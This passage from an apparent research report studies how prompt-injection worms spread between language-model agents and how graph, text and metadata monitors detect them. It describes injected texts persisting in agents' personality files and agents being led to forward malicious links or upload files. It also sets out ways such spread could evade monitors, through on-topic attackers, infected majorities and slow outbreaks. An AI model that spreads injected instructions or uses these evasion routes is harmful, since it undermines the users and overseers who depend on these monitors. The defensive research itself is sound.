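Software can supply some of the missing context by marking where a text came from. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) proposed a simple form of this called LLM Tagging. The software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message before the next agent receives it, so the receiver can tell it apart from a user's request. The tag helps an agent resist an infection but does not itself detect one.

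By itself, the tag reduced the success rate of attacks by only 5 percent, but it worked much better in combination with other measures. When the agents were also instructed never to modify the user's request, 3 percent of attacks succeeded. When the software instead repeated the user's request around each agent's message, 16 percent did. The tag worked best with marking, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's. With marking alone, 76 percent of attacks succeeded, but none did when tagging was added. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old models, and attacks that Lee and Tiwari had written by hand, so results today could be better or worse.

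A tag also traces a text back only one hop. The tag Chloe's assistant receives would name Ben's assistant as the sender, even though the text originated with the prankster. To trace it further, a defender would have to search earlier messages for the same passage or use lasting labels like those of RTW-A.

### When the wording drifts

Searching for a repeated passage works only while agents keep passing it on intact. In their ten-hop chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured both how often ideas infected new agents and how well they kept their original content. To measure the content, they let each infected agent look through its files, asked it questions designed to bring out the original idea, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 2. For some ideas, the score fell from hop to hop while the infection rate stayed steady. One idea began as an argument for American dominance,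 but by the later hops agents were passing on a concern for the stability of the computer systems they ran on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this drift. Agents tended to retell the idea in their own words, usually making it shorter and more agreeable. They also merged it with their standard personality file, which made it more like the helpful assistant the file describes.

Other texts lasted because agents copied them word for word. This was the usual pattern for four texts that made agents carry out an action, such as creating a file with an advertisement in it. After a small drop at the second hop, their infection rates stayed roughly constant. In 88 percent of these infections, the agent stored the text in its personality file. Agents that did so infected the next agent 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for agents that stored it elsewhere. A search that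 checked messages but not this file would therefore miss the copies most likely to spread.

The results from Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest where a matching detector would work, although they did not run one on their chains. Exact matching should work well on texts that agents copied word for word, because every hop adds another sender and receiver for the same string. It would work badly on a retold idea, because each new version would start again from a count of one. Comparing each agent's messages with its own sources, as in Virtual Donkey, is somewhat more likely to catch a retold idea, because it needs only some shared wording within a single hop.

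A defender also can't assume that a reworded injection will soon die out. Rewording weakened the worm in *AgentWorm*, but that worm had to deliver a particular command. Rewording does less damage to an idea that can change into almost anything and still spread.

A detector that compared meanings instead of words would probably recognise an idea retold from one hop to the next, but it would also find a great deal of harmless repetition. A good summary has the same meaning as its source, and a reply is normally about the same subject as the email it answers. DonkeyRail flagged so few paraphrases because it relies mainly on shared words, and a detector that compared meanings might flag most of them.

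The two ends of a long chain would also be hard to match by meaning. By the last hops, some versions shared little with the original except that they still led agents to pass something on. A detector that looked for this would have to judge what a text would lead an agent to do, which is payload inspection.

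## Monitors built for groups of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have built several monitors for groups of agents that work together on a task. Most treat the group as a graph, as GrIDS did with computers, but also read the agents' messages. Their published results are often good, but a defender who cannot read the messages could benefit only from the part of that performance due to the pattern of contacts.

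### Agents as nodes, messages as links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, described a design that several later monitors share. It has four parts:

1. Each agent is a node in a graph. If one agent can send messages to another, a link runs from the first to the second.
2. A small language model turns each agent's replies into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each node holds the embedding of its agent's replies, and each link holds one for the messages sent over it.
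3. A graph neural network updates each node's numbers using those of the agents that write to it. Researchers call this step message passing, although the numbers move only inside the monitor. The network learns from examples how to combine them.
4. A classifier turns each node's final numbers into a probability that the agent is under attack. The monitor then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it considers dangerous.

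Suppose Ana's assistant writes to Ben's, and Ben's writes to Chloe's. To keep the arithmetic short, let a single number stand for each embedding, from 0 for ordinary text to 1 for text typical of an attack. Ana's assistant starts at 0.9, Ben's at 0.2 and Chloe's at 0.1. In a simple form of message passing, each node moves halfway towards the average of its senders:

- Ana's assistant has no senders in the group, so it stays at 0.9.
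- Ben's moves to (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55.
- Chloe's moves to (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15.

If the classifier calculates 1/(1 + e^−(10h − 5)) from each new number h, the probabilities are 98, 62 and 3 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the monitor flags both Ana's and Ben's assistants, although Ben's own text looked harmless. A second round would raise Chloe's number to 0.35, because part of Ana's number would then have reached Chloe's through Ben's.

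In this example, the links therefore determine only whose text affects whose score. If the monitor could not read the text and gave all three assistants a 0.5, every average would also be 0.5, and all three would get the same probability however they were connected. A network that added up the senders' numbers instead of averaging them would reflect how many senders each agent had.

### Training on known attackers

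Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. They took questions from standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, combined them with randomly generated networks, and drew 800 samples.

In the main attack, the researchers instructed some agents, through their system prompts, to persuade the others of a wrong answer. They called this prompt injection, though they hid no instructions in material that the agents read. In two other attacks, the attacking agents either passed on an instruction from a tool's output or argued from false information in their memory. None of the attacks included an instruction for victims to recruit further agents, but a persuaded agent could still mislead its neighbours by repeating the wrong answer.

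G-Safeguard usually limited the damage. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share with wrong answers rose from 29 to 46 percent over three rounds of discussion without the monitor, but ended at 28 percent with it. In a random network of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share rose from 24 to 76 percent without the monitor and ended at 32 percent with it. Tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku were an exception, with more agents misbehaving when the monitor was used in all four network shapes (chain, tree, star and random). In the chain, for example, 29 percent misbehaved with the monitor, compared with 21 percent without it.

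G-Safeguard, trained on groups of eight agents, also worked on larger groups. It reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 51 to 12 percent in a group of 65, and from 23 to 2 percent in a group of 80.

Wang and colleagues call the monitor "topology-guided", but their tests contain little structural evidence of an attack. They fixed the links between agents before each conversation, and both attackers and normal agents replied to their neighbours in every round. A log of who wrote to whom would therefore look the same with or without an attack, as it did in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. A detector using this log alone could beat chance only if attackers tended to occupy particular positions in the network. The researchers did not test the monitor with the text removed.

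### Learning only from normal conversations

A defender rarely has labelled examples of the next attack, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained a monitor only on normal conversations. For each agent, the monitor combines the agent's own embedding, the average of its neighbours' embeddings, and the average of the whole group. To imitate attacks, they added random noise to some agents' embeddings and trained the monitor to keep normal agents close together and the altered ones far away.

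In use, BlindGuard measures how similar each agent's resulting numbers are to everyone else's. With N agents, the suspicion score of agent i is

s(i) = −(1/N) × (sum of the similarities between agent i and every agent)

The agent that least resembles the others gets the highest score. This suits groups where a few attackers disagree with many normal agents, but a worm could make infected agents the majority. If 25 of 30 assistants are infected and write alike, the five healthy ones may look like the outliers.

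Miao and colleagues compromised three agents in each attack, and in most tests the monitor flagged the three with the highest scores. A real defender would not know how many agents to flag. When limited to flagging two, the monitor still reduced the success of attacks in most cases. A version with a fixed threshold performed about as well in most settings, though attacks succeeded more often in a few.

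The measure of detection was the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked agent higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 50 percent for guessing. BlindGuard reached between 60 and 94 percent, depending on the attack and the shape of the network. G-Safeguard reached at least 94 percent when trained on examples of the same attack. When trained on the persuasion attack and tested on false memories, it fell to between 60 and 64 percent, while BlindGuard reached 73 to 79 percent.

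The same paper contains the closest thing to a test of structure against text. The researchers calculated the suspicion scores directly from the original embeddings, with no graph and no training, and compared the results with those of the full monitor:

| Network shape | Persuasion attack, text alone | Persuasion attack, full BlindGuard | False memories, text alone | False memories, full BlindGuard |
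|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 68% | 80% | 73% | 74% |
| Tree | 68% | 75% | 71% | 73% |
| Star | 66% | 86% | 72% | 76% |
| Random | 78% | 75% | 75% | 76% |

Text alone averaged 70 percent on the persuasion attack and 73 percent on false memories. The full monitor added nine points on the first and two on the second, but in the random network it did slightly worse than text alone on the persuasion attack. The added points can't all be credited to structure, because the full monitor also had the benefit of training. In a separate test, detection became much worse without the neighbour and group averages, but those averages also come from the text. No test kept the links and removed the text.

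Miao and colleagues argue that malicious agents usually stand out by what they say rather than by how they are connected. They also tested TAM, a general method for finding nodes that match their neighbours poorly. It scored between 45 and 71 percent, often close to chance. These scores are weak evidence against structural detection, because TAM used the same text embeddings as the other methods.

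BlindGuard's mistakes suggest how an agent worm might get past it. In one conversation about how likely a pupil was to have to hand in homework, the monitor could miss attackers that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework too. Similarly, an injection inside an otherwise ordinary email might barely change the email's embedding. BlindGuard could also flag normal agents that explained their reasoning in an unusual way.

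The network's structure was more useful for containment. In one star-shaped network, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the healthy agent at the centre. Cutting that agent's outgoing links still stopped the wrong answer from spreading, because the outer agents had no other way to reach one another. But in an office, cutting off a healthy coordinator would also block legitimate messages sent through it.

### Telling attackers from the agents they infect

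G-Safeguard and BlindGuard give each agent a single score, which doesn't distinguish agents that started the attack from agents that caught it from a neighbour. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates two probabilities for each agent, one that it is an original attacker and one that it is infected. The paper counts an agent as infected if the researchers did not control it and it behaved normally at first, but the attack later succeeded on it.

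They first checked whether it mattered to distinguish attackers from infected agents. When a defence dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 percent higher for memory attacks and 30 percent higher for tool attacks than when it dealt with both groups. Infected agents were therefore spreading the attack themselves.

INFA-Guard tracks each agent's text over time, using the latest embedding, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds so far. An agent that suddenly changes its answer may therefore stand out, even if the new answer would look normal coming from another agent.

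It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, each agent adds a penalty to the network's error:

penalty = p × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

Here p is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, a is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and b is the highest infection probability among them. If p is 0.8, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.41. If one neighbour is very probably an attacker and a is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.005. The network therefore learns not to label an agent infected when none of its neighbours could have infected it.

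Once in use, INFA-Guard applies the same idea to its own results. When an agent seems infected but has no suspicious neighbour, the monitor either relabels the agent as healthy or treats one of its neighbours as a threat, depending on how high the agent's infection probability is and whether that probability is rising.

This rule uses transmission more directly than anything else in these monitors, although the probabilities it adjusts still come from text. It also needs a graph that includes every route an injection can take. If a rota in a shared folder infects Ella's assistant, and the graph contains only messages between agents, INFA-Guard may find no infected neighbour and classify the assistant as healthy.

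In random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents, tool attacks succeeded 67.5 percent of the time without a defence, 13.1 percent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 percent with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks, the figures were 38.3, 18.0 and 6.1 percent. INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of healthy agents and has a language model clean up the replies of infected agents. Its results therefore reflect both detection and repair, and don't show how accurately it tells attackers from infected agents.

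### Paths through agents and tools

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes tools as well as agents in its graph and looks for dangerous paths through it. A language model first predicts which paths are normal and which could be attacks, and security experts revise the list. While the system runs, SentinelAgent builds the graph from traces collected with software such as OpenTelemetry. Other models check the text at each node and link for injections and misuse. When a path matches a known attack, the monitor repeats these checks more strictly, and if they find nothing, a person decides.

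He et al. considered a purely structural rule that would flag every unpredicted path, but rejected it because it would cause too many false positives.

The opposite problem, an attack that follows a normal path, arose in their first case study. Three agents in an email assistant sorted, summarised and answered incoming mail. One email asked the assistant to forward a notice with a malicious link to another person, and the answering agent did so. The message passed from the sorting agent to the answering agent and then to the email tool, the same path as an ordinary automatic reply. The monitor therefore had to rely on other evidence, mainly instructions in the email's text. One check used the recipient's address, which a defender could also read from metadata.

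The path was more informative in the second case study, on Microsoft's Magentic-One, a coordinator with three specialised agents. A file contained instructions to run a script, which uploaded another file to an outside server. The attack combined a sequence for reading a file with one for running code, each of which was normal on its own. A user could ask for both in one task, so even this path would not prove an attack. The two case studies show how the monitor works but give no detection or false positive rates.

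### Stopping text from re-entering the prompt

RTW-A, the defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, keeps untrusted text from returning to the model through files and relies much less on the text's content.

Suppose Ana's assistant saves a stranger's request in its task file. At the next scheduled check, the software withholds the file from the model as long as the assistant can take risky actions, so any instruction in the file has no effect. A separate program may still inspect the file and return a short result, such as whether its format is valid, because none of the stranger's words reach the model.

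Different rules apply to the files that define the agent's identity and policies, which it cannot change, and to its long-term memory. The agent can propose memory entries, but the software checks their content and accepts only those in a fixed format, with limited authority and an expiry date.

The researchers also tested ordinary permissions and found them insufficient. With messaging turned off, a worm could still persist in an agent but not spread, and with file writing turned off, it could spread but not persist. Turning off both prevented spread and persistence, but also kept the agent from doing its normal work. RTW-A is meant to leave these abilities in place and block only the dangerous sequence.

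RTW-A therefore blocks a route of infection but does not detect spread. It applies the same rule to a worm and a harmless message if both came from a stranger. It also acts within a single agent, before a second is infected, so a company could not use it to find out how many agents a worm had reached.

The researchers tested the defence on only one of their three frameworks. They report that it did not disrupt legitimate work, but they have not published how much it slows an agent down. The rules could also make some jobs harder. An agent that has read outside material may need approval to send a message. Ana's assistant answers strangers all day, so she might have to approve nearly every reply unless a separate check cleared each enquiry.

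### Monitors that use only metadata

An arXiv search in December 2026, covering papers since September 2025, found no detector that uses only links, counts and times to look for spread between agents. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

The closest work studies the encrypted network traffic of single agents. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents doing 20 kinds of task, from answering questions to attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. They then tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods, which could use the size, direction and timing of packets but not their contents.

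All 13 methods classified more than 90 percent of the test runs correctly, but so would a detector that never raised an alarm, because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless. Seven methods found fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, found 17 and raised two false alarms. The methods struggled most when a malicious task involved the same steps as a harmless one.

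These results show that metadata can reveal something about what an agent is doing, but they provide little evidence about detecting worms. The researchers gave the malicious agents their harmful tasks, and none infected another. Li and colleagues also hid the source and destination addresses so that the methods could not simply memorise them, but spread-based detection would need those addresses.

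*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) includes groups of agents, some with a central planner and others whose agents communicate directly. An observer records the encrypted traffic between each agent and its language model, and tries to identify the model or the group's task. The observer cannot see messages between agents, so it could not build a contact graph.

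Packet sizes may help detect infections that add no contacts. If an assistant adds a copied injection to an email it would have sent anyway, the recipient and perhaps the sending time stay the same, but the email gets longer. Length alone would be weak evidence, since people often add a paragraph or quote an earlier message.

Traffic data can also reveal more than a company intended to collect, including the contents of messages that the monitor never decrypts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of encrypted word fragments to identify the topic of 53 percent of an assistant's responses and reconstruct 27 percent of them.

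### Test groups and real deployments

The largest group in the G-Safeguard tests had 80 agents, and the largest in the BlindGuard tests had 50. SentinelAgent's two case studies involved three and four agents. The projection from *AgentWorm* involves 40,000 OpenClaw instances, 500 times the size of the largest of these groups.

Some of the methods would be hard to extend to 40,000 agents. BlindGuard compares every agent with every other, which takes 1,225 comparisons for 50 agents and about 800 million for 40,000. Miao and colleagues suggest approximations that would reduce this work. Getting access to the agents' messages is a harder problem, because OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers and no single monitor receives them all. An outbreak could also start with one infected agent among 40,000, whereas BlindGuard's tests began with three infected agents in groups of at most 50.

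A single office is closer to the test groups in size, but its agents behave differently. In most of the tests, every agent discussed the same question for only three rounds, so an attacker's wrong answer stood out. In the office, Ana's assistant writes about hall bookings, Ben's about dates and Chloe's about money. Their messages would differ even without an attack, and a monitor that looks for unusual messages might flag Chloe's assistant for sending an invoice.

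## Ordinary sharing, false alarms and slow outbreaks

Chloe's invoice is one of many harmless messages that a monitor could mistake for an attack. Some ordinary sharing looks very much like an outbreak, which complicates the third premise of spread-based detection, that the two leave different records.

Suppose a pipe bursts at the village hall on a Friday night. Ana's assistant emails the weekend's 40 hirers that the hall is closed and asks them to tell their guests. The hirers' assistants forward the notice, and some of the guests' assistants forward it again. Within an hour the same text has reached hundreds of agents, many of which had never been in contact, through chains of three or four hops. The fan-out, depth, growth and repeated wording would all suggest a worm, as would the instruction to pass the notice on. The notice is harmless because the people involved want it to spread,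 but a log of hand-offs doesn't record what they want.

Other kinds of harmless sharing resemble a worm in fewer ways:

| Kind of sharing | Resemblance to a worm | Difference in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | One sender reaches many agents at once | Few recipients pass it on |
| Long reply chain | The same quoted text appears in message after message | The same few agents keep writing to one another |
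| Template | Many agents send the same wording | Agents copy it from a shared file, if the log includes file reads |
| Setup instructions for code | Agents save the text, act on it and recommend it to others | Often none |
| Popular post | The number of readers rises quickly | Readers get it directly from the original post |

The premise therefore holds fairly well for newsletters but badly for urgent notices and useful instructions. How much this matters depends on how common each kind of message is.

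### What agents normally do on Moltbook

The largest public record of agents sharing content comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026, where agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, up to 6 October.

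Even joining Moltbook looks a little like an infection. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent joins by installing an add-on, which tells it to add an entry to its list of recurring tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent then fetches instructions from Moltbook's server and carries them out. Some agent worms persist in the same way.

Agents on Moltbook also respond very quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that, among posts that got comments, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds. Among the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of that period, 26 percent of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second. A two-minute hop, like the one recorded in *AgentWorm*, would not stand out for its speed.

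Long chains of replies are rarer. In 85.6 percent of threads with comments, every comment answered the original post directly, and only 0.5 percent of threads had replies three or more levels deep. De Marzo and colleagues found more nesting because they looked at discussions with at least 25 comments. Those discussions had a median depth of three levels, and few went beyond seven. Larger discussions were much wider but hardly any deeper.

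A chain of eight or more replies would therefore be unusual on Moltbook, but a worm can spread without producing one. An agent that reads an injection in one thread can post it in a new thread, where the depth starts again at zero. De Marzo and colleagues also excluded discussions with 100 or more comments when they measured depth. These were 0.49 percent of posts but had about 62 percent of all comments, so the baseline is missing the popular posts most likely to cause false alarms.

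Their data on timing are more encouraging. The percentage by which a post's comment count grew each half hour fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, and most posts went quiet within hours. A detector that estimates growth might therefore distinguish an ordinary post from a worm in its early exponential phase. But in the simulated offices of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the worm's growth rate also kept falling, so a worm that spread that way would look much like an ordinary post on this measure.

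Repeated wording is common. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 32.9 percent of 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days were duplicates, with the same title and body. In the largest community, Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 64 percent of 831,889 posts as automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, all in a fixed format. A detector like EarlyBird, which looks for one string from many senders, would probably flag these posts long before it flagged a worm.

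Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, traced 10,323 "cascades" among 90,704 agents. They counted a cascade when at least two agents used the same phrase of two to five words, so a common greeting could qualify, and nothing shows that one agent got the phrase from another. The cascade sizes still measure repetition. They follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so for every 1,000 phrases that reach a given size, about 27 reach ten times that size. A detector with a limit based on the typical phrase would keep flagging these rare but normal phrases.

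The presence of instructions would not distinguish a worm from ordinary sharing. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik in which 18.4 percent of posts urged readers to do something. The contact graph would not help much either. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites Williams and Ferdinand's finding that nearly all active agents become connected within a day, so almost any agent could have infected almost any other.

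An office would need its own baseline. Only 3.3 percent of the links between agents in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data ran in both directions. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers posts up to the end of July, also found mostly one-way exchanges, with fewer chains than on Reddit. Email assistants, by contrast, answer one another all day, so a limit on chain length that suited Moltbook might trigger constant false alarms at the village hall.

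### Many attempts, no clear outbreak

Moltbook attracted prompt injections immediately. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours from 28 to 31 January and found 506 (2.6 percent) containing instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them. They rated the platform's overall risk as critical and described some of the techniques as effective. But they did not count how many agents followed the instructions, and only discussed what an agent could do if it did.

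The 506 posts were injection attempts. One account wrote 60 of them, 59 of which were duplicates. Its posts asked agents to upvote them and follow certain accounts. An upvote might bring a post more readers, but it doesn't make the agent that gave it a new source of the injection. The injection spreads only when agents that receive it pass it on themselves, so the reproduction number can be zero however many attempts outsiders make.

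Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such chains in an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March. They first removed posts about one heavily promoted cryptocurrency token, which halved the archive. A keyword search for language about spreading, changing an agent's files or overriding its instructions left about 35,000 posts. A language model classified about 2,000 of these, written by some 400 authors, as real attempts at something like a mind virus. The researchers then ran three searches for related posts, matching them by shared links or unusual names, by shared ten-word sequences, and by similar meaning. All three found essentially the same groups.

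Several groups of posts looked like outbreaks until the researchers checked who had written them. The most prominent group promoted a community called m/askmoltys and asked agents to repeat the invitation in their future posts. Seven accounts wrote most of these posts, at such regular and closely matched times that one person probably ran them. A few other agents followed the instructions, so the text spread by one hop, but the other posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did. Epidemiologists would call this a common-source outbreak, in which the cases come from one source, such as contaminated food at a wedding, and not from each other.

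The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, an invented religion for agents. A single agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. Installing the religion's add-on overwrote an agent's personality file and memory, yet other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the installation instruction. Some of the interest may also have come from the agents' owners, since the religion was popular with people online.

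Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no mind virus spread successfully on Moltbook. They have good evidence against open, explicit spread. But their keywords could have missed subtler injections, and an archive of posts does not include agents' private files or their visits to other sites.

Those visits can be numerous. The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents* describes an experiment in which researchers posted links to a harmless site they controlled, and more than 1,000 different agent endpoints visited within a week. To a monitor, this would look like the strongest network signal in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which is one agent after another contacting the same unfamiliar server. But the agents had all read the researchers' own posts, and the article does not report that any of them passed the link on.

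### Why most alarms would be false

If outbreaks are rare, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Let h be the number of harmless hand-offs, f the false positive rate, w the number of hand-offs that carry a worm and d the share of those that the detector catches. Then

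share of alarms that are true = (d × w) / (d × w + f × h)

Suppose a large company's agents make a million harmless hand-offs and ten that carry a worm. A detector catches all ten and has a false positive rate of 1.5 percent, the same as Virtual Donkey's at its stricter threshold. It also flags 15,000 harmless hand-offs, so only 10 of 15,010 alarms, or about 0.07 percent, are true. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 1,250 hours. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to be one in 100,000.

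The search of the Moltbook archive shows the same effect with real posts. The keywords matched about 35,000 posts, but the language model judged only about 6 percent of them to be actual attempts.

The base rate also depends on what the monitor detects. Riegler and Gautam's sample contained 506 injections, or 2.6 percent of the total. A detector that caught all of them with a 1.5 percent false positive rate would also raise about 290 false alarms, so 64 percent of its alarms would be true. Transmission from agent to agent was far rarer. With the same false positive rate, a transmission detector run on the archive's remaining 700,000 posts would raise about 10,500 false alarms to find a handful of reposts. Monitors for spread therefore need a much lower false positive rate than monitors for injections.

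### Requiring several signals

A monitor can lower its false positive rate by waiting for several linked signals. For example, if a worm spreads from Ana's assistant to Ben's and then to Chloe's, the monitor could raise an alarm only after flagging both hand-offs as suspicious.

The table below illustrates the effect for a million harmless chains. The detector wrongly flags 1.5 percent of harmless hand-offs and catches 90 percent of hand-offs that carry a worm. In the last column, the hand-off after a false alarm has a 50 percent chance of being wrongly flagged too.

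| Consecutive flags required | Worm chains caught | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 81% | 225 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 3,750 |

If the detector's errors are independent, requiring a third flag nearly eliminates false alarms, but the detector misses more worms and has to wait for more infections. Most of this benefit disappears if the errors are related, which is likely because the harmless text that causes the first false flag often travels on to the next agent. If the detector flags Ana's assistant for pasting the terms of hire into an email, it will probably flag Ben's assistant for forwarding them.

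Different kinds of signal can also give false alarms at the same time. Moltbook's agents all follow instructions from the same server, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity in the days before and after the platform changed those instructions. On 25 February, Moltbook added a puzzle that agents had to solve before their posts became visible, and relaxed its advice about which accounts to follow. Posts rose from about 12,200 to 31,600 a day, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. After a redesign of the instructions around 1 March, posts fell by 48 percent. Other events may have contributed, but a monitor that tracked message volume, repeated text and the rate of growth could have raised three false alarms because of the February change.

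Shared ownership can have the same effect. The security company Wiz, cited by De Marzo and colleagues, found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. An owner who changed the settings of 88 agents at once could make them all behave differently on the same afternoon. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that nearly every X account linked to an agent was linked to only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Both findings can be true, because one person can open many X accounts and most registered agents never posted.

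Signals from different sources should share fewer errors. Checking whether an agent's memory file changes just after it reads a message is a more useful addition to an email count than a second count from the same mail server. But a user who asks an assistant to remember a template and send it to everyone would trigger both the memory check and the email count.

### Slow and selective spread

A known objection to spread-based detection is that it works worst on worms that spread slowly or to only a few agents. Detectors that measure rates flag unusually high activity within a set period, and a few extra events over several weeks are hard to distinguish from normal variation. Several older detectors, including GrIDS and the Email Mining Toolkit, had this weakness.

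An infection can spread slowly even without a cunning attacker. In the 36 small settings of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants over the whole run at the lightest workload and 4.6 at the heaviest. The infection could spread only as fast as people asked for documents, but on some models it still reached most of the assistants.

The usual reply is that a slow worm also gives defenders more time. If each infected agent infects two others, 1,023 agents are infected after nine generations. At two minutes per generation, this takes 18 minutes, and only an automatic response could be quick enough. At one week per generation, it takes nine weeks, which is long enough for people to investigate, clean up files and switch to a more resistant model.

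Slowness can also make a worm less infectious. Of the 53,809 Moltbook agents with at least five recorded actions, 93 percent had none in the last two days of the 40-day collection period. If a worm took weeks to make each hop, its host would often become inactive first, which would lower the worm's reproduction number. Choosing fewer targets can lower it too, perhaps below one. A slow worm is much more likely to spread from an office assistant that someone uses every day for years.

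However, the extra time also brings more false alarms. If the agents around this worm make a million harmless hand-offs a day and the detector wrongly flags 1.5 percent of them, it raises about 190 false alarms during the 18-minute outbreak. If it also catches every infection, roughly 84 percent of its alarms are true. Over nine weeks, it raises about 945,000 false alarms, and only 0.1 percent of its alarms are true. A longer observation period can recover some slow patterns, but it requires longer records. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first four generations of the outbreak by the end of the ninth week.
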